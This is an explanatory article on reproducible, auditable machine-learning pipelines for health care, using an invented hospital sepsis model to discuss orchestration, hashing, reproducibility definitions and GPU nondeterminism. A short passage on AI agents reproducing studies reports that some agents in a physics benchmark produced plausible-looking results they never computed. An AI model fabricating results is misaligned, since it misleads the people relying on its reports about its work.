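# Reproducible and auditable machine learning pipelines, and what health care requires of them

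## What a machine learning pipeline is and who asks questions of it

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of rules written by developers. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a large number of past examples. A machine learning pipeline is the series of steps that takes raw data to a trained, tested and deployed model. Together, the steps before and after training usually need far more code than training does.

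The engineers who build a pipeline want it to run on time and not break. Doctors who doubt a score, regulators and patients' families later ask which model was in use on a particular day and how it was produced. A hospital can answer them only if it kept the evidence at the time, because its data, code and software keep changing.

### One model, from hospital records to the ward

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals want to predict it because early identification lets staff give resuscitation and antimicrobial drugs in time, as Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes the later use of their model, COMPOSER, in hospital. Every hour, the system collects a patient's vital signs, laboratory results,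 age, other illnesses and medicines, and calculates a risk score for sepsis within the next four hours. The team set the alert threshold so that the model catches 80% of cases. Earlier work had found that only about one alert in five is correct at this threshold.

This example uses an invented hospital and invented figures. The hospital has a model of the same kind, which gives each inpatient a score between 0 and 1 every hour. A score of 0.30 or more alerts a nurse. The hospital retrains the model every January, April, July and October.

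Each retraining begins with extraction, a query that copies several years of patient data out of the hospital's record system. A cleaning step removes duplicate entries, converts all temperatures to one unit and applies a rule for blood tests that nobody ordered. Feature building turns the cleaned rows into the quantities the model uses, such as the rise in a patient's heart rate over six hours. The pipeline trains the model on some of the patients, tests it on the others, and writes a report of how many sepsis cases the new model caught and how many false alerts it raised. A clinical lead compares this report with the one for the current model and approves or rejects the new model. Deployment copies an approved model to the server that scores patients on the wards, and monitoring tracks its inputs and scores from then on.

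The steps come in much the same order outside medicine. Kreuzberger, Kühl and Hirschl (2023), in *Machine Learning Operations (MLOps)*, based a general design on 27 articles, a review of software tools and eight interviews with practitioners. In their design, the finished model goes into a registry, a central store of models, with a status such as "staging" that later changes to "production". The model is retrained if monitoring then detects falling accuracy or a drift in the incoming data. It can also be retrained on a schedule, as in the hospital.

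Monitoring is part of the pipeline because a failing model seldom crashes. It keeps giving answers that get worse. Talagala and Young (2020), in *The Emerging Practice of Operational ML*, report that practitioners had seen failures that looked like improvements, for instance when a broken model fell back on a default output and the performance figures rose. If a model on a hospital ward lost its laboratory feed and scored everyone as low risk, it would at first look as if the ward had fewer high-risk patients that week.

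### The working vocabulary

*MLHOps* (2023), a guide to these practices for health care, distinguishes an automated pipeline, which does a single job such as training a model, from an orchestrated one, which coordinates several automated jobs. The coordinating software, called an orchestrator, starts the steps in the right order, assigns them to machines and records what happened. Two widely used open-source orchestrators are Apache Airflow, which Airbnb created in 2014 for data work in general, and Kubeflow Pipelines, which came out of a Google-led project for machine learning (Marcos-Mercadé, Lopez-Novoa and Egaña Aranguren, *An Empirical Evaluation of Modern MLOps Frameworks*, 2026).

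An orchestrator works from a map of the steps and their dependencies, which engineers call a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. An arrow from one step to another means that the second cannot start until the first has finished. In the hospital's DAG, two arrows lead to the testing step, since it needs both the trained model and the patients whom the pipeline set aside. "Acyclic" means that no path along the arrows leads back to where it began; otherwise two steps could each wait for the other for ever. Retraining does not create a cycle, because the orchestrator runs the whole graph again from the start when monitoring or the schedule triggers it.

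Each such pass is a run, one execution of the pipeline with its own inputs, settings and outputs. The hospital has one pipeline and runs it four times a year, and nearly every question in an inquiry is about one particular run. Kubeflow's *Run and Recurring Run*, a page of the project's documentation, describes runs as an unchangeable log of everything a team has tried. An artifact is any file that a step reads or writes, such as a dataset, a model or a test report. The training step in Kubeflow's *Create, use, pass, and track ML artifacts* reads one artifact, a dataset, and writes another, a model with a note of the software that made it. The same page tells developers to treat input artifacts as unchangeable. If a step altered a file after reading it, the stored copy would no longer be the one used to train the model.

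According to Apache Airflow's *Dags*, a DAG specifies the order of the tasks, how many times to retry them and when they time out, but not what happens inside them. An orchestrator will therefore run a faulty cleaning step every quarter as reliably as a correct one.

Engineers compare hashes to tell whether two files are the same. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file's contents, and in practice it changes if any bit of the file changes. With the common formula SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. A file of ten million patient records also gives a string of 64 characters. If the hospital recorded the hash of its training data in January, anyone who has a file in September can recompute the hash and learn within minutes whether it is the same file. Comparing hashes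 doesn't show what changed, or whether the original data were correct.

### Hidden debt and the rise of MLOps

Much of the present concern with pipelines goes back to *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a paper by engineers at Google (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015). Sculley and colleagues applied the idea of technical debt, which the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 to describe the extra work that hastily written software creates later. They argued that machine learning systems accumulate the same debt as other software and more of their own, because their behavior depends on data as well as code, and the usual tools for tracing dependencies cover only the code.

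A mature system, they wrote, might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of ready-made packages. The paper reports one company's experience and gives no measurement for that split. Its lasting value is in the mechanisms it describes.

One of these is the principle that Sculley and colleagues called "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A trained model mixes its inputs, so no input is independent of the others. If the hospital's laboratory adopts a new lactate test, the next retraining may shift the weight that the model gives to heart rate, even though nobody changed the heart rate input. They extended the principle to settings and to the selection of data. A record of only the changes that seemed important at the time will therefore not be enough to reconstruct an old model.

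They also pointed out that a threshold set by hand can become invalid once a model updates on new data. At the hospital's threshold of 0.30, the January model might catch 80% of sepsis cases and the April model 70%.

In their 2015 paper, Sculley and colleagues criticized pipelines that grow without an overall design. As teams add data sources one at a time, data preparation tends to become what the paper called a "pipeline jungle" of joins, sampling steps and leftover intermediate files. Configuration fills up with special cases, such as a feature that the system logged wrongly between two dates. Sculley and colleagues wanted teams to design the pipeline as a whole. They also advised teams to review configuration as carefully as code and keep it in a repository, and they counted common processes with many manual steps as a warning sign.

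Machine learning operations, or MLOps, is the discipline that took up these problems. It was modelled on DevOps, a movement of 2008 and 2009 that tried to bring the people who write software closer to the people who keep it running, largely by automating tests and releases. *ML Operations*, a textbook chapter, dates the word MLOps to around 2018. That fits with a press release from February of that year, in which the Californian company ParallelM (2018) announced a product under the trademark MLOps. By June 2019, Sato (2019), a Google employee, was describing MLOps in *What Is ML Ops* as simply DevOps for machine learning. The computing association USENIX held the first conference on the subject that same year. Talagala, a co-founder of ParallelM, was one of the main people behind the conference, so someone who had helped introduce MLOps as a product name also helped establish it as the name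 of a profession.

MLOps has no settled definition. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024) sorted the definitions in use into eight types, including the automation of pipelines, the extension of DevOps, and a culture of cooperation between data scientists and IT staff. Kreuzberger and colleagues combined practices, concepts and culture in one definition and attached nine principles to it. The principles that matter most for an inquiry are workflow orchestration, reproducibility, versioning data, model and code, and logging details about every step. Kreuzberger's team justifies versioning partly by the needs of compliance and auditing.

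### A score from March, an inquiry in September

One evening in March the invented hospital's model gives a patient a score of 0.24. That is below the threshold, so no alert goes out. The patient proves to have had sepsis. In September an inquiry opens, and it puts five questions to the hospital:

1. Which version of the model gave the score?
2. What data, code and settings made that version?
3. Can the hospital make it again?
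4. Who approved it?
5. Can someone from outside check the answers?

A threshold that catches 80% of cases misses one in five even when everything works as intended, so the missed case alone does not show that anything was wrong with the model. Investigators have to find out whether this patient was one of those expected misses or whether, say, a cleaning step in January dropped a laboratory value that would have raised the score. By September the January model is no longer in use, because the hospital replaced it in April and again in July.

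Suppose first that the hospital's data scientists work in notebooks and keep their files in a shared folder. A notebook is a document that combines code, its results and written comments, and its user can run the pieces of code one at a time, in any order. The folder holds three model files with "final" in their names. The server log shows that the model gave a score of 0.24 but not which file the server loaded. The notebook contains the code as somebody last saved it in July. Its query goes to the live record system, where staff have since added late test results and corrected diagnoses, so it now returns different data. The only evidence that the model was approved is two people's memory of a meeting.

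Careful people can avoid most of this with dated copies and a written log, but only if they remember to keep them. Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) make the point more generally in *It Comes in Notebooks*, based on interviews with 13 practitioners in Europe. A person working in a notebook looks at each result and decides whether to go on, but none of that checking is saved in the file. When the code moves into an automated pipeline, that person is no longer there to check, so the team has to build substitutes: tests that stop a run if the data look wrong, saved copies of intermediate data, logs, and records of every experiment. The researchers call this postponed work "oversight debt". The interviews show in some detail what the work consists of, but they cannot show how common any of this is, because the sample was small and recruited through the researchers' own networks and social media.

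In September, a team with an orchestrated pipeline can look up the January run and find the hash of the training data, the exact version of the code, the settings (including the threshold) and the container image, a packaged copy of the software that the run used. It can repeat the run with the same inputs, although it may not get the same model. Its registry shows whose account moved the model into production, but not whether the account's owner had read the test report.

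The orchestrator's record of the January run stops at deployment, but the score dates from March. To connect the two, the team needs a separate log on the ward server that records each prediction with its inputs and the model version. One practitioner told Shome and colleagues that such records had let their team trace odd predictions to their causes. Another, who handled sensitive client data, said it was fundamental not to store any information. A hospital also has reason to trace odd predictions, but the inputs it would have to log are its patients' medical details.

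The notebooks also remain in use. Two of the interviewees complained of maintaining the same code in both a notebook for exploring and a script for production, and Shome and colleagues warn that the two versions can diverge without any error message. An analyst who reopens the old notebook to study the March case may be looking at code that the January run never used.

An outsider who wants to check the first team's answers has little to rely on beyond its members' word. The second team can show records for nearly every step, but it keeps them on its own servers, where the people under inquiry may also have permission to edit them.

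## What it means for a model to be reproducible

The inquiry's third question was whether the hospital can make the January model again. The answer depends on how closely the new model has to match the old one, and on which computer and data the hospital uses to make it. Researchers use "reproducible" for several degrees of match, so two members of the same team could honestly give opposite answers.

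### From identical bits to new patients

The strictest definitions of reproducibility require identical bits. A computation is deterministic if it gives identical bits each time on the same machine with the same software. It has bitwise reproducibility if it also gives identical bits on different hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because people often confuse them. A training run can produce the same bits every time on one graphics processor and different bits on another model of processor.

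The hospital can test for determinism by training twice on one server and comparing the hashes of the two model files. To test for bitwise reproducibility, it would run the second training on a different kind of machine. A mismatch needs checking, because a file that stores its creation time gets a new hash even when every number in the model is the same. Two matching runs also do not prove that a third would match.

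Computational reproducibility is looser than a bit-for-bit match. It requires the same data and code to give the same result within a stated tolerance. The result can be a summary figure, such as the share of sepsis cases the model catches, so two models can agree on it even when most of their bits differ. Replication means that a new study, with new data, reaches the same finding. For example, another hospital would collect its own patients' records, train its own model and test whether it predicts sepsis about as well.

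A deterministic computation passes any tolerance test when rerun on the same machine, but its results may still be wrong or fail to replicate. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) points out that a rerun can repeat a wrong result if nobody notices an error in the code.

### Where the words conflict

The definitions of computational reproducibility and replication above broadly follow the National Academies, who treat "reproducibility" and "computational reproducibility" as the same thing. They expect exactly equal numbers in many cases but allow an accepted range of variation for some research questions. Their "bitwise reproduction" requires only that the numbers be exactly equal, with no condition on hardware, so it is weaker than the property Donaghy and colleagues describe.

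The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results another team has obtained. The other team reproduces a result if it uses the original authors' artifacts, and replicates it if it uses artifacts that it developed independently. These definitions date from 2020, when ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* announced that the two terms were being swapped to match other fields. A "replicated" badge from 2019 is therefore equivalent to a "reproduced" badge today.

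The computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen treats the two ideas as one. In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), he calls an experiment reproducible if independent investigators can follow the original team's documentation and draw the same conclusions. When the original team repeats its own work, he calls that repeatability. He grades reproducibility by whether the outcome, the analysis or the interpretation matches. In the hospital's case, the outcome would be the individual patients' scores, the analysis would be the performance figures computed from them, and the interpretation would be the conclusion that the new model is good enough to use. An experiment can be reproducible in its interpretation even if the scores and the figures both differ.

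The table gives the term that applies in each case if the results agree.

| What happens | National Academies | ACM, since 2020 | Gundersen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's team reruns its own code on its own data | Reproducibility | Neither badge, since the team is the same | Repeatability |
| An outside team reruns the code and data on its own computers | Reproducibility | Reproduced | Reproducibility from text, code and data |
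| An outside team writes new code for the same data | Neither term fits | Replicated, if the data do not count as an artifact | Reproducibility from text and data |
| An outside team writes new code and collects new patients | Replicability | Replicated | Reproducibility from text alone |

If the hospital's own data scientists repeat the January run and get the same figures, the model is reproducible in the National Academies' sense. By Gundersen's definition, its reproducibility is still untested, because no independent investigator has tried to reproduce the result.

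### A test with a tolerance

ACM's definitions require a result to match "with stated precision", and sysartifacts' guide *Available Badges* has reviewers work "within the allowed tolerance". Neither phrase comes with a number, so each team has to choose one.

Before the rerun, the team writes down the inputs (data, code, settings and software), the metric, the value m₀ that the original run gave, and a tolerance ε. It repeats the run with the same inputs and gets a value m₁. The result counts as reproduced if

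|m₁ − m₀| ≤ ε

Suppose the metric is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The hospital reported an AUC of 0.818 in January. In September the team retrains the model five times from the same inputs, using nondeterministic software, and gets 0.812, 0.815, 0.817, 0.819 and 0.822. All five runs pass with a tolerance of 0.010, but only two pass with a tolerance of 0.002. If the team sets the tolerance after seeing these results, it can choose whether the model counts as reproducible.

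The spread of the five runs helps in choosing a tolerance. Their standard deviation is about 0.0038, though five runs give only a rough estimate. If the variation follows a normal curve, two ordinary runs will differ by less than 0.010 about 94% of the time, so the hospital could not reliably meet a much tighter tolerance. The spread also matters when the hospital approves new models. If the clinical lead accepts any model that beats the current one by 0.005, a rerun of the unchanged pipeline would pass about 18% of the time.

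The AUC describes all the test patients, whereas the inquiry is about one person. The five retrained models might give the March patient scores of 0.21, 0.24, 0.26, 0.29 and 0.33. Only the last score would have triggered an alert to a nurse, although all five models passed the test on AUC. In Gundersen's terms, the analysis is reproducible but the outcome is not. The inquiry should use this patient's own score as the metric, with a tolerance below 0.06, the distance between the original score of 0.24 and the alert threshold of 0.30. If the hospital kept the January model file, it can more simply run the patient's March readings through that file and check whether the score is 0.24. Retraining matters for establishing how the file was produced.

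### Three hard cases

**A new random seed.** Training usually involves random choices, such as the order in which the program reads patient records, and a seed is the number that fixes those choices. If someone reruns the January training with a new seed and gets a different model, the pipeline may still be deterministic, because the seed is one of its inputs. The rerun tests what McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, call statistical replicability, which is whether a result survives changes that should not matter, such as a new seed or a new division of patients into training and test groups. It is not strictly a test of computational reproducibility, which requires the same inputs. (They call an exact rerun "technical replicability", another conflict in terminology.) The hospital needs both tests. If the January seed gives 0.818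 every time while twenty other seeds average 0.790, the hospital can reproduce its result perfectly even though the result was largely luck.

Because staff keep correcting the hospital's records, the January query returns different rows in September, and their hash does not match the recorded one. A different AUC would then prove nothing about the pipeline, because the inputs differ. A similar AUC would be mildly reassuring, but it would not be a replication either, since most of the patients are the same. The test requires a saved copy of the January data. That copy also contains January's errors, so it is the right data for an inquiry into what the hospital did, but not for building a better model.

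Studies based on large public databases can also become hard to reproduce when the data change. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, tried to reproduce papers based on SEER, a US cancer registry. The registry dropped Detroit from its April 2022 release, and researchers using current releases cannot recreate some of the exact patient groups in older papers. For 39 of the claims the team could not reproduce, it attributed the failure to data problems such as revised records and changed population counts.

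Suppose the pipeline sends nurses' notes to a company's remote language model, and the answer, "infection suspected" or not, becomes one of the sepsis model's inputs. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, warns that the vendor can change the model or withdraw it. If the vendor withdraws it, nobody can repeat that step, even within a loose tolerance. Even while the model is available, the hospital cannot show that it is calling the same one as in January, because it has no model file to hash.

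If the hospital saved the withdrawn model's answers, it can still use them as input to rerun every later step. The National Academies recommend keeping the intermediate results and outputs of steps that nobody can reproduce in principle, and a step that relied on a withdrawn model is a clear example. The hospital could also attempt a replication with another company's model, but the inquiry would learn little from it about the score from March.

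### Drummond's objection

Some researchers doubt that reruns are worth the trouble. Drummond (2009) makes the fullest case for this doubt in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, a workshop paper answering colleagues who wanted authors to submit all their code and data with each article. He used the two words in the opposite way from the National Academies, calling the exact rerun "replicability". *Replicability vs. reproducibility*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, says that other authors then picked up the confusion.

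Drummond argued that scientists use experiments to decide which ideas to accept, and that a second experiment supports an idea more strongly the more it differs from the first. In his example, Rømer inferred in the 1670s from the eclipses of one of Jupiter's moons that light takes time to travel, but many astronomers preferred other explanations that involved Jupiter's orbit. More than fifty years later, Bradley's work on the apparent positions of stars, which had almost nothing in common with Rømer's, convinced most astronomers. An exact rerun contains no differences, so it adds no support to the idea. In a short version of his argument posted online, Drummond called it "more of a policing exercise than a scientific one". He did not believe that fraud was common enough to justify the extra work for authors and reviewers.

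Readers of the online version objected. Soeren Sonnenburg, the lead author of the proposal Drummond had criticized, replied that he often struggled even to get the same results as a published paper. Tom Fawcett asked what the distinction would mean for an actual machine learning experiment. Drummond used the example of the idea that unlabeled examples can improve a classifier, and said the way to support it was to use different software, data and parameters.

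The biostatistician Roger Peng responded to a later version of the argument in *Reproducible Research* (2012). He agreed with most of Drummond's objections but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that a rerun is often the only feasible check, because modern analyses are so complex and money for full replication is so scarce. Shared code and data also give critics the materials to challenge a finding. Peng conceded that reruns are a poor defense against fraud, because a cheat can easily make fraudulent results reproducible.

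Although Gundersen has spent years promoting open code, his view is closer to Drummond's than one might expect. He writes that having another person run the same program on the same hardware has "little if any value", because the only difference is who pushed the button. He sees more value in a rerun on a different computer with different supporting software. He also argues that full sharing lets an outsider replace one part of the experiment, leave the rest alone, and see whether the conclusion holds.

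Drummond repeated his case in *Reproducible research: a minority opinion* (2018). He seems to be right on the question he posed, since repeating the January run a hundred times would give no new evidence that the model helps patients with sepsis. But the inquiry needs to establish whether the hospital built the model the way it says it did, and Drummond allowed that a rerun can confirm this. Policing, though a minor part of science, is a large part of an inquiry. He was also thinking mainly of fraud, while a rerun can equally expose an honest mistake, such as a model file that came from a different version of the code than the one recorded.

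### How often reproduction succeeds

The early studies in health care mostly measured whether reproduction was possible. In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) looked at 28 studies that predicted deaths among intensive care patients using MIMIC, a public database of admissions to a Boston hospital. They applied each paper's stated rules for including patients and compared the resulting patient count with the published one. Across 38 experiments, half of the counts were off by 25% or more, and the largest gap was 11,767 patients.

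Some gaps had plausible explanations. Several papers on deaths within a year had apparently excluded, without saying so, patients who died in the hospital. One of the closest matches, 10,066 patients in the paper and 10,696 in the reconstruction, came from a study whose methods a PhD thesis described in detail. Johnson and colleagues had already excluded two studies because their rules were too complex to reproduce, so the results probably understate the problem a little. They worked from the papers' text and did not rerun the original code, so their study is evidence of how well researchers describe their data and does not measure the rate of computational reproducibility.

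McDermott and colleagues covered more papers in less depth. They annotated over 300 by hand, including more than 100 on machine learning for health, and recorded whether each met the basic conditions for a rerun.

| Share of papers, approximate | Health | Computer vision | Language processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released code | 13% | 37% | 50% |
| Used public data | 51% | over 90% | over 90% |
| Used more than one dataset | 19% | 83% | 66% |
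| Reported the variation in their results | 38% | 17% | 33% |

Privacy explains much of the shortfall in shared data, but it is a weaker reason for not sharing code. Health papers ranked first only for reporting variation in their results, and even then most gave a single figure, so a reader could not have judged how close a reproduced result must be to count as a match.

Others have rerun the original code. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2023) trace systematic attempts to rerun the notebooks that accompany biomedical papers to a volunteer event in 2017, whose work they continued.

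In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) give more recent figures for AI research in general. They selected 30 highly cited studies and were able to include 22, of which they reproduced six fully and five partly. They succeeded at least partly with six of the seven studies whose authors had shared both code and data, and with five of the fifteen whose authors had shared only data. Poor documentation didn't matter for code, as long as the code was available, but poorly documented data often led to failure.

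Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used those two success rates to estimate how the reproducibility of AI research has changed. They used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, when another 27% had open data only. They estimate that about 64% of the 2024 research is reproducible, which is the sum of 64% multiplied by 0.86 and 27% multiplied by 0.33. The same calculation gives 28% for 2014.

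The improvement in sharing is well documented, but the 64% is much less certain. It counts partial successes, and its most important number comes from only seven papers. The 95% confidence interval for six out of seven is about 49% to 97%. Papers with private data add nothing to the total because Coakley and colleagues had no success rate for them, and a paper on a hospital's sepsis model would normally be in that group.

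### AI agents that reproduce studies

Direct reproduction has been rare because it takes so much time. In 2026 several groups tried using AI agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps, to reproduce studies. Liu and colleagues gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20 papers, the SEER cancer data and the relevant manuals. The agent wrote its own analysis code, and a number counted as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published one. The agent reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims, and the rate for individual papers ranged from 53.3% to 99.5%. A finding often contains several claims, and the agent reproduced every claim in 579 of 901 findings, or 64%. The papers reported statistical analyses of cancer records, which are simpler to repeat than training a model.

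Agents score much lower when they must rebuild a whole experiment. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) set 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best of ten agent set-ups earned 59% of the available partial credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks. *RECLAIM* (2026) found that agents reproduced machine learning papers much less often when they did not have the code, and the best agent reproduced 15% of the papers it had to implement from scratch. People have done better, though on an older set of papers. The researcher Edward Raff reproduced 162 of 255 without using the authors' code.

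Agents also sometimes make up results, which matters for an audit. In *PRBench* (2026), a set of 30 physics tasks, no agent completed a reproduction from start to finish, and some produced plausible-looking outputs that they had never computed. The agents tested were from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Still, anyone who relies on an agent's report that a result matches should check the log of what the agent ran.

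Easy reruns also weaken Drummond's objection, because an agent that has rebuilt an analysis can then vary it. Liu and colleagues had agents change one choice at a time, such as which tumors to include, and repeat the calculation. The agents flagged 55 of the 579 fully reproduced findings, or 9.5%, as possibly sensitive to such a choice. A medical expert on the team examined ten flagged cases and found that nine did not seriously threaten the paper's conclusions and one needed further review. Replication itself is harder to automate. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests agents on replication with 39 cases from the social and behavioral sciences, without giving them the new data.

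If the hospital saved January's code, data and settings, an agent could probably do much of the work of repeating the run for the inquiry. Missing data would be a more serious obstacle than mistakes by the agent. Liu and colleagues' agent could not reproduce 420 claims, 212 because the data were unavailable and 48 because the agent made a mistake.

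## Why the same code and data can produce a different model

The hospital retrained its model five times in September with the same recorded inputs and got five different models. This could happen because someone forgot to set a random seed, or because of the way graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training, add up long lists of numbers.

### Seeds and the order of the data

A neural network starts training with random values for its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The program then shuffles the patient records into batches, and it may also alter some records slightly or switch off random parts of the network to keep the model from memorizing its examples. The seed fixes all of these choices.

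But one program often contains several random number generators. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used training library, gives separate commands for seeding PyTorch, Python and the numerical library NumPy, and adds that other libraries may need their own. If the hospital's team seeds only PyTorch but picks its test patients with NumPy, every run tests the model on a different group.

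A seed makes a shuffle rearrange list positions the same way each time, regardless of which patient is in each position. If the January query does not specify a sort order, the database may return the same rows in a different order, and the same shuffle then puts different patients in the first batch.

The number of workers, the parallel processes that prepare the data, can also affect the model. PyTorch gives each worker its own seed. Suppose the pipeline adds random noise to every heart rate. With two workers, the first prepares batches 1, 3 and 5. With four, it prepares batches 1, 5 and 9, so batch 3 gets its noise from another worker's random sequence. If each worker reads its own share of a data stream, the order of the records changes as well. An engineer who adds workers to speed up training may therefore get a different model without changing the seed or the data.

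### Why the order of an addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, explains the consequence with a format of three digits. Adding 1230 and 23.4 gives 1253.4, which the format has to store as 1250. Because every addition can lose digits in this way, the order of the additions affects the result:

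(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the usual 64-bit format, the numbers that can be represented near 1e20 are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 has no effect. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

Training rarely involves such extreme values, but it often sums thousands of terms of different sizes. The post also reports that adding eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

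The order can change because of an automatic speed test. cuDNN, a GPU library, has several routines for convolution, an operation that slides a small filter along an image or a series of readings. With its benchmarking feature on, the library times several routines and uses the fastest for the rest of the run. When two routines take almost the same time, small timing variations can change which one is used in the next run, even on the same machine.

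The order of addition can also vary within a single routine. A GPU splits a long sum among many cores. In an operation called an atomic add, each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on which cores finish first. Atomic adds remain common in the backward pass, the stage of training that calculates how each weight should change. PyTorch lists one in the default backward pass of FlashAttention, a fast routine for the part of a network that relates pieces of its input to each other.

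Different chips can give different answers even when the program is the same. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a small multiplication whose exact answer is about 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returns 0.0020 and an NVIDIA L40S returns 0, because hardware designs differ in how they round and combine the products. Badash and colleagues worked out enough of these rules to repeat the GPUs' matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor. The method requires knowing which GPU did the original work, so a hospital should record the GPU model with each run.

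Software updates can have the same effect. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out that when a program arrives without finished machine code, the GPU's driver translates it as it loads, so a driver update can change the bits of the result. Training on ordinary processors doesn't remove the problem. They note that Intel guarantees identical results from its math library oneMKL only while the program, the processor instructions it uses and the number of threads stay the same.

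### How one bit becomes a different model

A difference in the last digit matters only if it grows during training, which Summers and Dinneen (2021) tested in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a small image classifier with every source of randomness fixed, then trained it again after changing one starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

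| Point in training | Original | One bit changed | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 pass through the data | 25.56% | 25.74% | 0.18 |
| After 2 passes | 31.12% | 33.45% | 2.33 |
| After 3 passes | 30.85% | 41.27% | 10.42 |
| End of training (500 passes) | 90.0% | 90.12% | about 0.1 |

The gap grows because training calculates each correction from the current weights. Slightly different weights lead to a slightly different correction, which makes the next weights differ more. Both models learned the task about equally well, but across 100 runs with a one-bit change, pairs of models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images. When Summers and Dinneen varied every source of randomness at once, the figure was 10.7%. Nondeterminism in cuDNN alone gave 10.5%, so fixing the seeds while leaving the GPU routines nondeterministic would have barely reduced the disagreement.

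The hospital's five models also performed similarly overall but gave noticeably different scores for one patient. In the image experiments, accuracy had a standard deviation of only about a quarter of a percentage point, so someone looking only at accuracy would have little reason to expect that one image in ten would get a different label.

Simple models are largely unaffected. When Summers and Dinneen trained linear models with the same one-bit changes, no test predictions changed. The instability appeared when they added a single hidden layer, a set of intermediate calculations between input and output. A hospital that uses logistic regression, a linear model common in medicine, could therefore expect nearly the same model from each rerun if training runs to completion.

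It is less clear when during training a network is most sensitive. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that changing as little as one weight early in training reliably made two otherwise identical runs diverge, and that the effect shrank quickly when they made the change later. Summers and Dinneen had found that keeping the first 50 of 500 passes identical reduced the final variation only slightly. The experiments are not directly comparable, because Kwok and colleagues made a single change and then gave both copies identical randomness, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the randomness differ until the end. Kwok and colleagues also found that networks already trained on another task were far more stable, although further pre-training made some language models less stable. If the hospital adapts an existing network instead of starting from random weights, its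 reruns will probably vary less.

### Language models at temperature zero

Even after training, a model with fixed weights can also give different answers to the same input. The remote language model that reads the nurses' notes could do this.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The same note often gets different answers on repeated runs even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token and the answer should not vary.

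Thinking Machines Lab showed that atomic adds, which many engineers blamed for differences between runs, are not the main cause, since the calculations that generate text usually contain none. The same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on a GPU, gives identical bits every time.

To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. GPU programs, called kernels, often split their sums differently for different batch sizes, which can change the output. Someone who knew every request in the batch could predict the output exactly, but an individual user has no control over the other requests. A kernel is batch-invariant if it produces the same bits for a request whatever the batch size.

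To measure the effect, the lab asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of them 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so later differences can be much larger.

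The lab then rewrote the kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention so that each adds its terms in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention kernel. The matrix multiplication kernel on its own was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's.

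Such differences can also change benchmark results. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For one model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy on a set of mathematics competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across these set-ups.

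Other papers often repeat this figure as a variation of "up to 9%", but it is a standard deviation of 9 points, so the best and worst set-ups differed by more than that. However, the test had only 30 questions, so each was worth 3.3 points. The same model's standard deviation was about 1 point on a set of 500 problems.

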